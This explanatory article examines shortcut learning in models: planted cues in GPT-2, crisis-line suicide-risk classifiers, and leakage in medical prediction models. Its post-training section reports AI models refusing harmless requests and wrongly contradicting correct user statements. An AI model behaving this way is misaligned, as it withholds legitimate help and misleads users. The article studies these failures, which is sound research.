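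At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, the average effect was still substantial but varied widely between pairs. On negative reviews, the "positive" name lowered accuracy by about 15 points for two of the pairs and by less than one point for the other two. So 25 examples can be enough to teach a model a shortcut, but often are not.

Training can pick up a name found in only one review in a thousand. By the measures used for the invented helpline, such a name has almost no recall but perfect precision, whereas the models' reading of the reviews was right only about three-quarters of the time. Following the name is therefore the surest way to reduce the loss on the few reviews that contain it, and it doesn't affect the loss on the rest.

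At the 0.1% frequency, the planted name still lowered accuracy by an average of 4 points when a fifth of the reviews containing it had the opposite label. Because the pairs differed so much, this average suggests that imperfect cues can matter but doesn't reliably show how much.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced which parts of the network made the names affect the output. Each layer of GPT-2 contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The researchers ran a model on a review with a planted name, replaced one component's internal values with those it had produced for a neutral name, and measured how much the output changed. Replacing the values of a few attention heads in the last layers changed it most. These heads took information from the name's position in the text and pushed the output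 directly towards a label. That information came mainly from the feed-forward blocks, especially the one in the first layer.

To check this route, the researchers fed it the values from the "negative" name while the text contained a neutral one. That alone reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative reviews. Switching off the heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 and left accuracy on the original reviews almost unchanged. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the values at the name's position contain nothing about later words, and the push they give towards "negative" does not reflect praise in the next sentence.

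### Does scale or pretraining help?

GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and newer models should do better. A model pretrained on a large, varied collection already has useful features before it sees the labelled examples, so relying on a coincidence in those examples improves its predictions less. The image models that D'Amour and colleagues tested fit this pattern. A network trained only on the standard photo collection scored 76% on ordinary test pictures and 20% on heavily pixelated ones, while a larger network, pretrained on far more images, scored 86% and 56%. But the choice of seed still mattered. Across copies of the larger network trained with different seeds, accuracy varied about five times as much on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings as on the standard test.

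Pretraining can also affect which cues a model relies on, even when model size changes little. Ravuru and Srivastava compared BERT and RoBERTa, which differ mainly in their pretraining. RoBERTa did not depend on the cues for "contradiction" that BERT relied on. For the sentiment of film reviews, the same method found no surface pattern that the models depended on.

More recent language models can also rely little on suspected shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026) uses versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral to predict how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation. When only a small output layer, or head, was trained, removing a suspected shortcut almost never changed a prediction. Fully retrained models were somewhat more sensitive. In the worst case, 11% of Qwen's predictions changed on one data set, compared with none when only the head was trained. This suggests that a pretrained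 model can pick up a data set's coincidences during fine-tuning, and that limiting how much of the model changes may reduce this. These results apply only to the shortcuts that were removed in the tests.

Contrary evidence comes from some of the most capable models of late 2025. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines assistants, which have to work out from a request what kind of response it calls for. Developers teach this with separate batches of examples, and each batch can have its own accidental features. If the coding examples are unusually formal, for instance, a model may learn to answer formal requests with code. In another case, the form of a question led Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to correct a sum that was already right. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

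The researchers ran an automated search for such misplaced responses. The table lists three Anthropic models, from the smallest tier to the largest, with the share of 75 search results that were clear failures for each.

| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that misses the user's needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
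| Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |

The largest model did far better on contradictions and refusals but not on code, and it did worse than the smallest on analysis. Because the search looks for prompts that cause failures, these figures don't measure how often users would encounter them, but they show that moving to a larger model can reduce one learned association and leave another in place. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the average failure rate was generally still in the tens of percent, so the failures were not just the result of the original wording.

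Tests of other kinds of model have had similar results. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 124 misleading patterns on 15 large models that answer questions about images, and even the best models often relied on the patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but somewhat reduced overall performance. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject matter. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are weaker evidence because the researchers could not confirm that these models had trained on the data set containing the links. The researchers also did not test reasoning models.

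Scale and better pretraining can therefore weaken a model's reliance on particular cues, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming that a large model is free of them. Good accuracy on unfamiliar data doesn't establish this either. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) ranked popular question-answering models by their accuracy on data from other sources and by their measured reliance on known shortcuts. Accuracy on some of these outside data sets was a good indicator of shortcut reliance, but the rankings from others had no correlation with it and were less informative than an ordinary held-out test. One likely reason is that different question-answering data sets contain the same types of shortcut, so a model can use the same shortcuts on new data and still score well.

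## Crisis lines: why painkiller names outranked the word "suicide"

When Crisis Text Line launched in 2013, it used a list of words instead of a trained classifier. Its staff chose 50 words, mostly by instinct, that they thought a person at high risk would use, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". If any of them appeared in someone's opening messages, a program marked the conversation as imminent risk and moved it to the top of the queue. In examples Crisis Text Line gives, "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" raised a false alarm because it contains "suicidal", and the program missed a message from someone already on the way to a dangerous place if it used none of the 50 words.

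The developers then tried several standard classifiers, but most ready-made tools were designed for formal language, and people in distress text informally. So the developers built their own model, which split the opening messages into single words and short phrases. It scored each by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the label, a high-risk rating from the counsellor. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance.

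Crisis Text Line reports that, on more than 45,000 new conversations, the model was 90.2% accurate, raised 52% fewer false alarms than the list and had a 13% lower miss rate. It no longer flagged messages such as "I lost a friend to suicide two months ago". It flagged a person who wrote of wanting to "take my life", and another who had already taken an overdose of a common painkiller and regretted it.

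*Detecting Crisis*, a later post from Crisis Text Line, describes the next version, an ensemble of deep neural networks that produce a joint score. The service had 65 million messages by then. According to the post, the ensemble identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, and many words indicated high risk more strongly than "suicide" alone. The 86% is a recall figure, and the post doesn't give the precision. A program that flagged 86% of all conversations at random would, on average, also find 86% of the people at risk.

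In 2020 Crisis Text Line published some of these words in *Everybody Hurts*, a national report covering August 2013 to the end of 2019. The report's word cloud sizes each word by how likely a conversation containing it is to end in an active rescue. The cloud includes painkiller names, "suicide" and "die", but also "midnight", "vampire" and "looney".

### What PMI rewards

PMI is the base-2 logarithm of lift:

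PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ P(label | word) / P(label) ]

Each increase of 1 in PMI therefore doubles the lift. A PMI of 0 means a lift of 1, so the word makes no difference. A PMI of 1 means a lift of 2, and a PMI of 2 means a lift of 4. A negative PMI means the label is less common than usual when the word appears.

Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, and 1,000 of them end in an active rescue. The figures in this table are invented.

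| Conversations | Number | Ending in rescue | Rescue rate | PMI | Share of all rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing "suicide" | 20,000 | 600 | 3% | 1.58 | 60% |
| Containing a painkiller name | 800 | 100 | 12.5% | 3.64 | 10% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0 | 100% |

Conversations containing painkiller names end in rescue about four times as often as those containing "suicide", but they account for only a sixth as many rescues. Painkiller names are more useful if counsellors can move only 800 conversations to the front of the queue. The 800 conversations with painkiller names will include 100 that end in rescue, while 800 picked at random from those containing "suicide" will include about 24. "Suicide" is far better if the aim is to miss as few people as possible, and it also has the higher AUC (0.70 against 0.55).

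Pointwise mutual information (PMI) describes only the conversations in which a word appears, and doesn't reflect how many there are. Ordinary mutual information is the average of PMI over all four combinations of word or no word and rescue or no rescue, weighted by how often each occurs. It is 0.0056 bits for "suicide" and 0.0025 bits for painkiller names. Both values are small because most conversations end without a rescue whatever words they contain, but knowing whether "suicide" appears is more than twice as informative.

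A common word cannot reach the top of a PMI ranking. Lift also equals P(word | label) / P(word), and the numerator is at most 1, so lift cannot exceed 1 / P(word). A word found in 20% of conversations has a maximum lift of 5 and a maximum PMI of 2.32. Even if all 1,000 rescues had involved the word "suicide", the word would still have ranked below painkiller names. Because people contact the service about suicide so often, some rarer word was almost certain to outrank it.

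PMI can overrate very rare words. If a word appears in only one conversation, and that conversation ends in a rescue, its PMI is log₂ 100, or 6.64, the highest possible score in this example. Developers can ignore words below a minimum count or check the scores on new conversations. Without the counts, a reader cannot tell whether "vampire" is in Crisis Text Line's cloud because of a real pattern or just a handful of conversations.

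A model with the reported accuracy could still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose the service in the invented example replaced its alarm on the word "suicide" with a model that made the same relative improvements as Crisis Text Line's. False alarms would fall by 52%, from 19,400 to 9,312, and missed rescues by 13%, from 400 to 348. Accuracy would rise from 80.2% to 90.3%, almost the same as the published figure, but only 652 of the 9,964 flagged conversations, or 6.5%, would end in a rescue. Crisis Text Line's model may have had much better precision, but the three percentages it published are not enough to calculate it.

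### How other uses dilute "suicide"

People write "suicide" for many reasons, and most of them are not an emergency. A rescue rate of 3% for the word is an average over all these uses. The 20,000 invented conversations could divide like this:

| What the person is writing about | Conversations | Ending in rescue | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own urgent danger | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| Their own thoughts, without urgency | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
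| Someone else's death | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| A denial that they are suicidal | 3,000 | 5 | 0.2% |
| All | 20,000 | 600 | 3% |

When people use the word "suicide" about their own urgent danger, the rescue rate is twice that for painkiller names. The other 18,000 conversations containing the word bring the average down. A program that looks for single words cannot distinguish these uses, which is why Crisis Text Line's model also scored phrases. If all 3,000 denials, and no other conversations, contained the phrase "not suicidal", it would have a PMI of about −2.6 and would count against a rescue. Phrases of two or three words still miss a denial that comes a sentence later, which a neural network that processes the whole message can in principle use.

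Crisis Text Line's own figures suggest that the dilution is real. It reports that people mentioned suicidal thoughts in 28% of conversations, and that just under 1% of all conversations ended in a rescue. So even if every rescue came from a conversation that mentioned such thoughts, about 96% of those conversations ended without a rescue.

The pattern also appears outside crisis services. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* analyses what young people typed on their phones. Suicide-related language made up between 0.06% and 0.39% of entries, depending on the data set, and most of it did not express a genuine, current risk to the writer. Even so, those who typed it more often were more likely to have suicidal thoughts or a history of them.

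Painkiller names have harmless uses too, such as talk about headaches. But people have less reason to mention a headache when they write to a crisis line, so a larger share of the mentions there may concern an overdose. The same words would be weak evidence of suicide risk at a pharmacy's help desk, where nearly everyone names a medicine.

### What counsellors and supervisors record

Crisis Text Line defined imminent risk by four conditions: the person wants to die, has a specific plan, has access to the means and intends to act within 24 hours. A person who names a painkiller may be telling the counsellor about the means, and sometimes that an attempt has already begun, while the word "suicide" may express only the desire. The painkiller's name is therefore close to being part of the concept as the service defined it, which makes its higher ranking much less surprising.

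A less favourable explanation is that counsellors' questions prompt people to name painkillers. When someone mentions suicidal thoughts, Crisis Text Line's counsellors ask about a plan, a method and a timeframe, so the person may name a painkiller only after the counsellor already has reason to worry. The word would then reflect the counsellor's response to the risk. A model that reads only the opening messages largely avoids this problem, because the counsellor has not yet joined. But in its published comparisons of words, the service does not specify whether it counted them in the opening messages or in whole conversations. Counting both ways would show how much of the effect comes from the counsellors' questions.

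The label matters as much as the word. Crisis services keep several records that people can easily mistake for one another:

- a topic tag, which records that the conversation was about suicide;
- a risk rating, which records how much danger the counsellor thought the person was in;
- an active rescue, which records that the service called for help.

None of them records whether the person attempted suicide. Someone who ends the conversation calmly and makes an attempt the next day counts as a case without a rescue. Someone who would not have made an attempt may still receive an unwanted rescue, which may cause harm.

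At Crisis Text Line, a supervisor decides whether to call emergency services. Counsellors first try to agree on a safety plan, and the service calls for help if this fails or if an attempt has started. In its report, Crisis Text Line counts 30,500 active rescues and 51,100 conversations in which a person had suicidal thoughts, a plan, a method and a timeframe but agreed to a safety plan. If everyone in both groups met the definition of imminent risk, 37% of them had a rescue.

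A word that predicts rescue therefore predicts both that the person is in danger and that a safety plan will not be enough. Someone who has already taken an overdose needs medical help even if they agree to a safety plan, which may be a large part of why painkiller names did so well. If so, the names are good evidence that a person needs an ambulance now, but they would be weaker evidence of who is most likely to act among people who have not yet done so.

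Risk ratings have a different weakness. The original program highlighted urgent conversations in orange, so counsellors could see its prediction before they rated the risk themselves. If the highlight made them more likely to rate a person as high-risk, the next model would have learned partly from the previous program's predictions. Crisis Text Line describes the exchange between predictions and counsellors' feedback as instrumental in retraining its neural model. Such feedback is a sensible way to correct errors, provided that some counsellors give their ratings without seeing the prediction.

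The post is also unclear about the neural model's label. It says the model learned to predict suicide risk from all conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide". The tag may have been the label, or only a way to select conversations for training. If it was the label, the model learned to recognise conversations about suicide, which are far more common than emergencies.

### Sixteen times more likely than what?

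Nancy Lublin, then the service's chief executive, gave the best-known figure in 2017. She told Wollner that the service is sixteen times more likely to end up calling 911 when a person names one of three common painkillers than when the person writes "suicide". The 2020 report gives a ratio of 4.4 for a pill emoji and 1.6 for a crying face, but the report's announcement, Crisis Text Line (2020), gives 1.4 for the crying face. The announcement repeats the claim that painkiller names make a 911 call more likely, but gives no number.

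These ratios measure different things, so neither result updates the other, and the drop from 16 to 4.4 does not show that the effect weakened. Lublin compared painkiller names with the word "suicide", but the report does not state what it compared the emoji with. If the comparison was with all conversations, about 4% of conversations containing a pill emoji ended in a rescue, since the overall rate was just under 1%. If the comparison was with conversations containing "suicide", the rate for the emoji could have been higher.

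Lublin's figure is arithmetically possible only if the rescue rate for "suicide" is at most 6.25%, because the rate for painkiller names would be sixteen times higher and cannot exceed 100%. If the rate for "suicide" were 3%, as in the invented example, the rate for painkiller names would be 48%. If it were 1%, the rate for painkiller names would be 16%. The ratio is the same in both cases, but a service would respond very differently to a word that leads to a rescue about half the time than to one that does so about a sixth of the time.

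The missing counts are a bigger problem, because a rescue rate of 12.5% could come from 100 rescues in 800 conversations or from one in eight. The 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 15% with 800 conversations, but less than 1% to more than 50% with eight. Analysts who score thousands of words and publish those with the highest ratios will also tend to pick words whose ratios are too high by chance, and those ratios will usually shrink on new data.

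Even the number of rescues is uncertain. The 2020 report gives 26,300 emergency calls in one place and 30,500 active rescues in another, apparently for the same six years. Different counting rules might explain the difference, which is too small to account for a ratio of sixteen. But the figures come from an interview with the chief executive, a publicity report and a press release, none of which includes the counts needed to recalculate them. It is reasonable to think from these figures that painkiller names mattered, but they are too unreliable to show by how much.

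### Plans and means against low mood

Outside researchers have tested a broader version of the claim, that talk of plans and means separates urgent cases better than talk of sadness does. The closest test uses Crisis Text Line's data. *Estimating suicide risk from text* (Michalowski, 2026) describes a study that Daniel Low, Satra Ghosh and colleagues published that September in the *Journal of Psychopathology and Clinical Science*. They analysed about 16,000 conversations, grouped by the service's assessments: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts without imminent risk, and imminent risk.

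The researchers used a lexicon, a fixed list of words and phrases for each of 49 known risk factors, such as loneliness and hopelessness. The language model GPT-4 Turbo drafted the lists and clinical experts then validated them, according to the preprint *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models*. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the final version has about 60 terms per factor, which makes nearly 3,000 in total. *Text Psychometrics* uses the same lexicon. It counts the terms for each factor, divides by the length of the text and enters the results into a logistic regression, a model that learns one weight per factor.

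According to the preprint, active suicidal thoughts and direct self-injury were stronger signs of imminent risk than passive suicidal thoughts and depressed mood. Exame adds that references to lethal means and substance use carried more weight than low mood or fatigue, with anxiety and emotional pain in between. These results are broadly consistent with the painkiller finding, but they do not confirm the ratio of sixteen because the weights apply to whole risk factors rather than individual words.

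The definition of the label also helps explain the result. The imminent-risk group consisted of people who had a plan for suicide or intended to die within 48 hours, so a phrase about a plan nearly restates the label. Low mood is not part of the definition and can predict the label only if people in this group talk about it more than others do.

A lexicon shares some weaknesses with the original 50 words. It can miss unlisted expressions and may not account for a word's context. Its main advantage is that people can inspect it. *Speech and text psychometrics* (Low, 2024) presents it as an interpretable baseline that can guarantee that certain high-risk phrases are flagged. Because it covers 49 risk factors, it also has broader content validity than a list chosen by instinct. In the preprint's tests, it performed about as well as some deep learning models.

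Evidence from a different service supports the same conclusion. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,309 chats from Sahar, an Israeli online crisis service. Every chat involved suicide risk. In 312 of them, a volunteer and a supervisor judged the danger imminent and brought in the police or the online child protection bureau. The researchers counted phrases from a lexicon based on theories of suicide and used a logistic regression to separate those 312 chats from the other 2,997.

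The table gives some of the odds ratios. With the other categories held constant, a ratio above 1 means that chats with more language of that kind had higher odds of being imminent-risk, and a ratio below 1 means they had lower odds.

| Language about | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with a specific plan and intent | 1.77 |
| Suicidal thoughts in general | 1.30 |
| Tolerance of pain | 1.21 |
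| Loneliness | 1.16 |
| Emotional pain | 0.87 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.81 |

The value of 0.81 for depression comes from a comparison with other suicidal people, many of whom were describing long-term suffering without an immediate intention to act. It does not mean that depression protects people from suicide, and a comparison with the general population could show the reverse. Grimland, Benatov and colleagues had earlier sorted 17,654 chats into suicidal and not suicidal in *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats*. A feature can help identify suicidal chats but count against risk when suicidal people are compared with each other, so a service that needs to make both distinctions should not assume that the same warning words will work for each.

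Levi-Belz and colleagues point out that the service's procedures may inflate their strongest result. When a person discloses a plan and intent, the volunteer normally tells the supervisor, who may call the police. The model was trained to predict that call, so it partly learned the service's own rule. But suicidal thoughts without a plan also predicted imminent risk, and they do not routinely lead to a rescue, so the procedure is unlikely to be the full explanation.

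The model was not accurate enough to make decisions by itself. Its AUC was 0.688, its recall 49.2% and its precision 46.7%, so it missed about half of the imminent-risk chats, and more than half of its alarms were false. Any model that reads only opening messages may be limited because some signs of risk become predictive later. Talk of plans and suicidal thoughts predicted imminent risk a quarter of the way through the chat, but talk of deliberate self-harm became a significant predictor only around the middle.

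In a German study, Thomas and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to detect suicidal thoughts and behaviours in messages to a text counselling service for young people. Their model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 44% better than a baseline's. An attribution method, which assigns each feature a share of a prediction, highlighted references to oneself, negation, expressions of low self-esteem and absolutist language, such as "always" or "never". None of these features refers to suicide or a means of suicide. A lexicon of risk factors would include low self-esteem but probably not negation, so the features a study reports depend partly on the inputs researchers give the model.

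### When the counsellor may be wrong

All of these models learn from someone's judgement. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when the model and that person disagree. The study used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text service in the western United States whose counsellors are licensed clinical social workers or eligible for a licence. Counsellors had rated 85.3% of the conversations as lower risk. The researchers combined moderate risk, high risk and emergency referral into a "higher risk" label, which covered the other 14.7%.

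The researchers compared a neural network based on RoBERTa with a simpler model that gave more weight to words and two-word phrases that appeared often in one conversation but rarely in others.

| Model | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.904 | 62.0% | 59.5% |
| Word-based model | 0.882 | 39.5% | 75.6% |

The two models have similar AUCs, although the neural network has much higher recall. The word-based model flagged fewer conversations, and a larger share of its flags were correct, so lowering its threshold might have closed much of the recall gap. Word counts alone therefore provided most of the information that either model used to rank these conversations.

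An AUC of 0.90 is also easier to reach at SafeUT than at Sahar. SafeUT's lower-risk group included conversations that had nothing to do with suicide, whereas Levi-Belz and colleagues compared suicidal people with one another. The SafeUT models also took whole conversations as input, including the counsellor's messages. A counsellor who has recognised the danger may discuss emergency help or a safety plan, and those messages can help the model predict the rating. That isn't a problem when checking a counsellor's records afterwards, but it means the result cannot show how well the model would rank people waiting in a queue.

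Four reviewers reread the 65 test conversations that the neural network had classified differently from the counsellor. In 32 of them, the counsellor had rated the risk higher than the model had. The reviewers agreed with the model in 15 of those 32 and with the counsellor in 17.

The paper's text and results table give conflicting figures for the 33 false alarms. According to the text, the reviewers judged only 40% of these conversations to be lower risk, which implies that they agreed with the model's classification in about 20. The table lists only 13 (39.4%) as higher risk, which implies that they agreed in just those 13. It also lists 20 conversations that included some discussion of suicide, but that is not the same as higher risk. The table is probably more reliable because it gives a count as well as a percentage, but only a correction or the underlying ratings could confirm which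 figure is right.

The choice affects the model's estimated precision. The model found about 56 of the roughly 88 higher-risk conversations in the test set and raised 33 false alarms, so its precision was about 63%. If 13 of those false alarms were really higher risk, precision rises to about 78%, and if 20 were, to about 85%. On either reading, some of the model's apparent errors were mistakes or debatable judgements in the labels.

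Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned appropriate signs of risk despite inconsistent ratings, which is possible if the inconsistencies are mostly random. But the reviewers saw only the conversation, while counsellors could also see a person's earlier contacts with the service, so a rating that looks wrong from the text may have been right. The reviewers also reread only the conversations on which the model and the counsellor disagreed, so they could discover that the model was right after all, but not that both had made the same mistake. Finding shared mistakes would require also rereading a sample of the conversations on which the two agreed.

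## Medical records and scans: features that record the care, not the illness

Hospital records reflect doctors' suspicions, much as a painkiller's name may appear in a crisis conversation only because a worried counsellor asked about a plan. A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, and the order enters the record long before the result. A classifier can then predict the infection from the order alone.

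Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a serious infection. Doctors suspect infection in 100 patients and order cultures for all of them, and 40 of the 100 turn out to be infected. Infection is eight times as common among patients with a culture order as among all patients, so a classifier trained to predict infection learns to flag patients with an order. Its recall is 80%, its precision 40% and its AUC 0.87. But it flags only patients the doctors already suspect, and it misses the same ten infected patients the doctors missed, because none of them had a culture order.

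### Why asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia

Traces of care can also make a dangerous condition look safe. In the mid-1990s, a large project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. One of the project's data sets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. It had 46 features for each patient, including age, medical history, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

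Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on another of the project's data sets, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they concluded that the pattern was probably real. Doctors usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

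The rule was true of the records and wrong for the decision. A hospital choosing whom to admit needs to know who would die if sent home, while the records show who died after the care they received:

- needed: P(death | asthma, sent home)
- learned: P(death | asthma) = Σ P(care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, care), summed over the kinds of care

Suppose 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if sent home and 5% would die in intensive care, and doctors send 95% to intensive care and the rest home. Their recorded death rate is then 5.75%, about half the rate for all patients. If a hospital sent them all home because of this figure, deaths per 1,000 asthma patients would rise from about 58 to 200. A held-out test would not reveal the danger, because the patients in the test data received the same intensive care as those in the training data.

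Caruana (2017) adds in conference slides that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. They would still come in early after a hospital adopted the model, so that part of their advantage would last. The part that comes from intensive care would end as soon as the hospital acted on the model's prediction. The records don't separate the two effects, and the doctors' explanation was informed but not based on measurement. To measure each effect, a hospital would have to send some asthma patients home at random, and Caruana points out that collecting such data would be unethical.

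The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network could have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it by hand.

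Their caution now looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model on the same 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few pairs of features, so people can inspect each one. It found the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody in the original project had noticed. Caruana's team suspects that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care.

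The model also used missing measurements to predict risk. It predicted lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look healthy. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a recorded value of zero, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost every healthy adult. For most patients, this feature therefore indicated that staff had not been concerned about their heart rate.

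### The hour of a blood test

If the absence of a test is informative, the timing of a test may be too. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, compared the two kinds of information. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006 to predict who would be alive three years later. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they first checked whether having the test at all was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race, and found an association for 233. Having the test was associated with lower survival for 211 of these and higher survival for 22, including tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

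The researchers then compared how accurately a test's timing and its result predicted survival. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. The result included the value and whether the laboratory had marked it as high or low. Timing was more accurate for 118 of the 174 tests compared.

Overall, 94.3% of patients with a normal white blood cell count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But that order could reverse depending on the circumstances of the test.

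| Normal result | Survival | Abnormal result | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 am, or repeat one within a day, unless they think the patient is ill. Many of the early-morning tests were for patients already in hospital, but the setting accounted for only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival. The hour reflects the doctor's judgement without itself affecting the patient's health. That judgement may rest on the patient's appearance, history and complaints, most of which a blood count cannot capture.

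These results compare two simple models for each test, so they do not show that timing would beat a model that used the whole record. Three-year survival is also a broad outcome, and a sign that someone was in hospital will help predict it. Predicting a narrower outcome, such as a particular infection, could depend much more on the test result.

Sicker patients have more tests, so their records are fuller. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the first, healthiest class. Developers who train only on patients with plenty of data will therefore train mostly on sick patients. Uneven testing can also create patterns that look biological. *Using routinely collected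 clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Researchers later traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sickest patients.

Timing is an unreliable feature because schedules differ between hospitals. Hospitals commonly collect routine blood samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. If a hospital moved its routine collection to 4 am, tests at that hour would become ordinary, and a model trained on the old schedule would overestimate the danger to those patients. The kidney-injury models described earlier had this weakness, since their predictions changed when researchers shifted the time of day in the records.

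### A sepsis alarm after the doctor has acted

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make organs fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment is associated with fewer deaths. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, is among the most widely used tools for predicting it in the United States. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes during a patient's stay, and one of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics.

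In many evaluations of such models, researchers count every prediction made before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, but doctors often begin treatment earlier. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore tested the Epic model with an earlier cut-off. This was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis. They took that order as a sign that clinicians had recognised the illness. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis, and used each stay's highest score before the cut-off. The recall and precision below are for a score of 6, the threshold for the hospital's alarm.

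| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, precision is about equal to the base rate, so a patient flagged before treatment was about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. The middle row is not a fair test of early warning because, for most sepsis patients, it includes predictions made after doctors had acted. Doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the criteria were met in 84.8% of sepsis cases.

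Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage. More generally, a label leaks when the inputs contain information that exists only because someone has already recognised the outcome. This information can be accurate and make a model very good at identifying sepsis, but still be useless because it enters the record too late for clinicians to get ahead with treatment (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024).

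Some of the Epic model's fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 is not evidence of leakage, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less information to work with. The median record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. The researchers also trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. A drop of about 0.09 can therefore occur without any use of orders. The remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, less than half, is consistent with reliance on what doctors did.

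The method of scoring each stay may also help explain how an AUC could fall slightly below 0.5. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while patients without it stayed a median of 86 hours. If the highest score for a patient without sepsis could come from any point in the stay, that score had much more time to rise.

When Kamran and colleagues used only orders for antibiotics or fluids as the cut-off, the AUC was 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. This test addresses the objection that the strictest cut-off, which also counts lactate tests, is too strict. A lactate test was the first sign of treatment in 47.1% of sepsis cases, but a doctor may order one as a precaution without being convinced, so an alarm that arrived after the lactate test but before the antibiotics could still help.

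A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its positive impact. Both this and the Michigan results could be true, because an alarm might speed up treatment that a doctor is only considering, or reach a colleague who has not seen the patient. But Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model. An AUC cannot show whether the model helps patients, because it does not measure what staff do in response to an alarm.

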